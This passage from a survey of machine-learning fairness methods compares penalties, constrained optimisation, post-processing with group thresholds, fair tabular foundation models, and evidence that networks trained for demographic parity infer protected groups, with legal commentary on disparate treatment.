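The two augmented Lagrangian methods, which combine a multiplier with a squared penalty, reduced both measures by more than the variation between runs. The plain version cut the parity measure by 41% and raised the error rate by 3.5 percentage points. The penalty method and Stochastic Ghost, which solves a small constrained problem at each step, produced differences mostly within one standard deviation.

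The switching method takes a step on the constraint when the model violates it and on the loss otherwise. It reduced the Wasserstein distance between the groups from 0.183 to 0.018, but its parity and odds measures were slightly worse than with no fairness term. Kliachkin and colleagues give conflicting explanations for this. They first write that the method met the constraint best of all, and later that their settings led it to favour the loss over the constraint.

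The test set is also small, at 1,792 people. If the two groups were the same size, the standard error of the demographic parity gap would be about 0.02. The error is larger than that because the non-white group is smaller. Repeated runs on the same split would not show this uncertainty.

In the benchmark, the main advantage of constraints over penalties was that they were easier to tune. On census data from Virginia with five marital-status groups, a tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods, though it eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. Finding the right penalty weight took preliminary runs, and the results were sensitive to it, whereas the constrained methods, especially the smoothed augmented Lagrangian, worked well across a range of settings. Khatti and colleagues reported the same pattern.

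Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) instead constrained selection rates, using a differentiable surrogate, in a companion paper, *humancompatible.train*. They required the selection rate of each of five groups to be within 0.05 of the overall rate, and both algorithms they tried kept to this limit in five one-minute runs. They compared the results only with an unconstrained network, so the experiment does not show whether a penalty would have done as well. The limit also allows a gap of 0.10 between two groups, because one can be 0.05 above the overall rate and the other 0.05 below it.

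### Training against separate thresholds

The most serious challenge to training-time methods is a 2023 study by Cruz and Hardt, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They compared pre-processing, training-time and post-processing methods in thousands of model evaluations on several tabular datasets, measuring unfairness by the gaps in error rates between groups. Post-processing achieved trade-offs between accuracy and fairness at least as good as those of every other method they could evaluate.

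"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" attributes earlier claims that other methods outperform post-processing to two mistakes. The first is comparing methods built on different underlying models. If a new method uses boosted trees and the post-processed baseline uses logistic regression, the new method may win because trees predict better. The second is comparing methods at different tolerances, such as a model with a gap of 0.05 and a baseline with a gap of 0. The baseline has given up more accuracy to meet a stricter limit.

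Models trained for fairness are hard to compare when they differ in both gap and accuracy, as the surrogates do in Yao and colleagues' table. "Unprocessing", which reverses post-processing, addresses this. It takes a model trained for fairness and gives each group the threshold that makes the model most accurate, ignoring the gap. This shows how good the model's scores are without the fairness limit. Researchers can then compare all the models on an equal footing and post-process the most accurate one to meet any chosen limit on the gap.

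Theory from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) predicts this result. They argued that if a score is close to the best possible one, applying thresholds to it gives a classifier close to the best possible fair one. Boosted trees trained on large tables probably produce scores that are close enough.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, directly estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could have at a given gap. They do this by applying the best pair of group thresholds for that gap to each person's probability of being qualified. They then compare this limit with four existing methods, including a differentiable penalty from the fairret software library and the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, on artificial data, labelled images and Adult.

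Averaged over five runs, the penalty and the reductions method both had higher error than the estimated limit at the same gap. Many of the methods also fell short of the limit where the fairness requirement had no effect, which Sharma and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting. Whatever the cause, that part of the shortfall comes from the underlying model and not the surrogate, which is Cruz and Hardt's first point.

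The true probabilities for the Adult dataset are unknown, so Sharma and colleagues estimated them with a logistic regression. The limit for Adult is therefore only as good as that model. The limit also assumes that the classifier may use each person's group, so a method without that information usually can't reach it.

The case for post-processing is weaker for images. Sakata and Fukuchi's method, which trains a network to account for the thresholds applied afterward, clearly outperformed plain post-processing on the image dataset CelebA, but its advantage on the tabular dataset Adult was within the noise. A deep network may use capacity on distinctions that stop mattering once the thresholds change, while a model of a small table loses less this way. Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, so this result does not contradict theirs.

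### Models that do not train on the task

Tabular foundation models are a recent alternative to training a classifier for each dataset. They are trained in advance on a very large number of datasets, many of them artificial. Given a set of labelled examples, a model then predicts the labels of new people without changing its parameters. Because this step does not minimise a loss, an engineer cannot add a fairness penalty to it, so any fairness has to come from the earlier training.

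In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) use an adversary to hide the protected attribute. For each artificial dataset, they pick one feature at random, treat it as the protected attribute, and train a second output of the network to predict it. They reverse that output's gradient before it reaches the rest of the network, which therefore learns to make the attribute hard to predict. At prediction time, the engineer marks one column of the examples as protected, but the model is not given the group of each new person.

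One study tested its method on 120 census tasks, which combined five questions, three protected attributes and eight states, and on twelve tasks from other datasets. Compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model, the method improved the fairness measures by 32% to 75% and reduced accuracy by 2% to 11%. The most accurate ordinary models, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, were also the least fair on average. Older methods such as logistic regression and boosted trees were nearly as unfair and less accurate.

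The averages cover 120 tasks, but these come from only 40 combinations of question and state, so they are not 120 independent tests. The fair model also uses a deliberately lightweight architecture, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to its design rather than its fairness objective. The same problem affects the comparison with FairPFN, an earlier foundation model trained for a different, causal definition of fairness, and Kenfack and colleagues say that comparison should not count as a controlled test.

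### A parity limit that reverses equal opportunity

Rivas and Frank's experiment, from November 2026, is the most detailed account of what happens within the groups when a surrogate penalty succeeds. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on Adult, without giving either model each person's sex. They were mainly interested in robustness, so they used adversarial training in another sense of the term. At each step, they slightly altered the numerical features of the training examples in the direction that raised the loss, so that the model learned to resist such changes.

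The fairness surrogate is the difference between men's and women's average probabilities. Its square was required to stay below a budget, $\tau$. A budget of 0.015 allows an average difference of up to $\sqrt{0.015}$, or 12.2 percentage points. The table shows the true gaps on unaltered test data, as men's rate minus women's, in percentage points.

| Budget $\tau$ | Surrogate gap allowed | Parity gap, logistic | Parity gap, network | Equal opportunity gap, logistic | Equal opportunity gap, network |
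|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no limit | 18.5 | 18.3 | 17.3 ± 4.3 | 8.7 ± 4.9 |
| 0.025 | 15.8 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 9.7 ± 6.3 | 2.1 ± 4.4 |
| 0.020 | 14.1 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 3.6 ± 4.9 | −2.8 ± 4.8 |
| 0.015 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.0 | −3.0 ± 4.4 | −8.7 ± 5.4 |
| 0.010 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 | −7.4 ± 2.5 | −13.5 ± 2.1 |
| 0.005 | 7.1 | 1.3 | 4.1 | −17.9 ± 5.1 | −21.6 ± 2.9 |

When the surrogate gap was limited to 0.015, the true demographic parity gap was about half what it was without a limit. The reductions were similar, at 52% and 49%, when Rivas and Frank altered the test data to mislead the models. The true gap was below the surrogate limit at every setting, and the difference grew as the limit was tightened. One likely reason is that the surrogate also counts differences among people far below the threshold, whom the classifier rejects anyway.

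Without a limit, high-earning men were more likely than high-earning women to be correctly selected, but this equal opportunity gap reversed under a tight limit. At the tightest limit, the reversed gap was about as large as the original for the logistic regression and more than twice as large for the network.

The results in the middle of the table are less certain. At 0.015, the logistic regression's gap of −3.0 is within one standard deviation of zero. Rivas and Frank followed 24 paths, one for each combination of model, seed and strength of attack on the test data. The gap's sign changed in 18 of them, at varying budgets.

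The parity gap narrowed mainly because the model selected fewer men. In the logistic regression at 0.015, men's selection rate fell from 24.9% to 16.5%, while women's rose from 6.4% to 7.3%, so the fall for men accounts for nine tenths of the improvement. Men's true positive rate fell from 57.6% to 41.8%. About 31% of men in Adult are high earners, so the additional high earners the model rejected make up 4.9% of all men, or nearly three fifths of the net fall in men's selections. Rivas and Frank call this levelling down and argue that a smaller gap is therefore an incomplete measure of whether people are better off.

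They also derive an identity that shows why the reversal was to be expected. If $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the base rates, then

$$\Delta_{DP} = b_A\,\Delta_{EO} + (1-b_A)(\text{FPR}_A-\text{FPR}_B) + (b_A-b_B)(\text{TPR}_B-\text{FPR}_B).$$

With men as group A and base rates of 0.31 and 0.11, the three terms for the logistic regression at 0.015 are about −0.9, 1.6 and 8.4 percentage points, which add up to the measured 9.1. Nearly all of the remaining parity gap comes from the last term, the difference in base rates. To cancel it, the model has to make the first term negative, by selecting a smaller share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, or the second, by selecting a smaller share of low-earning men than of low-earning women. Training made the first term negative. The HSIC experiment by Liu and colleagues, which used a different surrogate on the same dataset, Adult, also reduced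 the parity gap and enlarged the equal opportunity gap.

The experiment didn't include a model trained with the fairness limit but without the altered examples, so it can't show whether adversarial training affected the reversal, though the identity suggests that the reversal would happen without it. Accuracy also fell. For the logistic regression, balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, dropped from 74.0% to 69.1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 61.1% at 0.005. Guessing gives 50%.

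### Whether a network infers the group

Rivas and Frank removed sex from the features, as most studies of surrogates do, so that the model could not treat men and women differently. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) argue that a deep network trained for demographic parity often treats groups differently even without being given the group as an input. They could predict race or gender from the internal state of networks trained with fairness penalties, and their predictions were more accurate when training pushed harder for parity.

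They then built the same behaviour on purpose. Their network has two outputs, or heads, computed from the same internal features. One predicts the task label and the other predicts the protected attribute. After training, they merge the two heads into one. This is possible because each head is a weighted sum of the same features $\Phi(x)$. If $w$ and $v$ are the weights of the task head and the group head, and $t$ sets how strongly the group counts, then

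$$w\cdot\Phi(x)-t\,v\cdot\Phi(x)=(w-t\,v)\cdot\Phi(x),$$

which is an ordinary single head. Nothing in the finished network's architecture reveals that it has a part for guessing the group.

Suppose two people both have a task score of 0.5 and $t$ is 0.3. The group head gives the first a score of 3, meaning that person almost certainly belongs to A, and the second a score of −3. The merged scores are −0.4 and 1.4, so the network rejects the first person and selects the second. This has the same effect as using task-score cutoffs of 0.9 for the first and −0.9 for the second.

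The merged network closely reproduced the decisions of networks trained with existing fairness methods. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues could also recover the accurate but unfair classifier by combining a fair network with the group head. A network might contain information about gender without using it, but if undoing the group head's contribution restores the unfair classifier, the network was using that information.

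The theory of the best group-blind classifier also supports this. Song and colleagues' formula sets a higher threshold for people who probably belong to the favoured group, so a network can lower its penalised loss by estimating that probability, and a heavier penalty makes the estimate more useful. Many datasets make the estimate easy. Faces usually show a person's sex, and the relationship feature in Adult includes the values "husband" and "wife". Bendekgey and Sudderth note that even a reviewer's prose carries information about gender.

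Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues conclude that existing fairness methods involve disparate treatment and are likely unlawful in many situations under US law. If they are right, the main legal advantage of training-time methods over separate thresholds is mostly appearance, and a company would do better to use separate thresholds that an auditor can see.

Not all legal scholars accept that awareness of a group amounts to discrimination. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues that designers can take race into account in many ways, some of which do not discriminate against anyone, so a court should first ask what a particular method does. Her article is not a reply to the experiments, but it bears on the legal conclusion drawn from them. Under her approach, using race to check a model for bias would be easier to defend than using a network that applies a higher threshold to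 people it classifies as white.

The strength of the finding probably varies with the data. A linear model with few features can guess the group only crudely, which leaves levelling down as one of the few ways to close a gap. Kenfack and colleagues' adversary works in the opposite direction from the two-headed network, penalizing the model for retaining any information about the attribute. Such methods are the natural way to test how much fairness remains when a network cannot infer the group. Their 2% to 11% loss in accuracy suggests a trade-off between this fairness and accuracy, though the smaller architecture may account for some of the loss.
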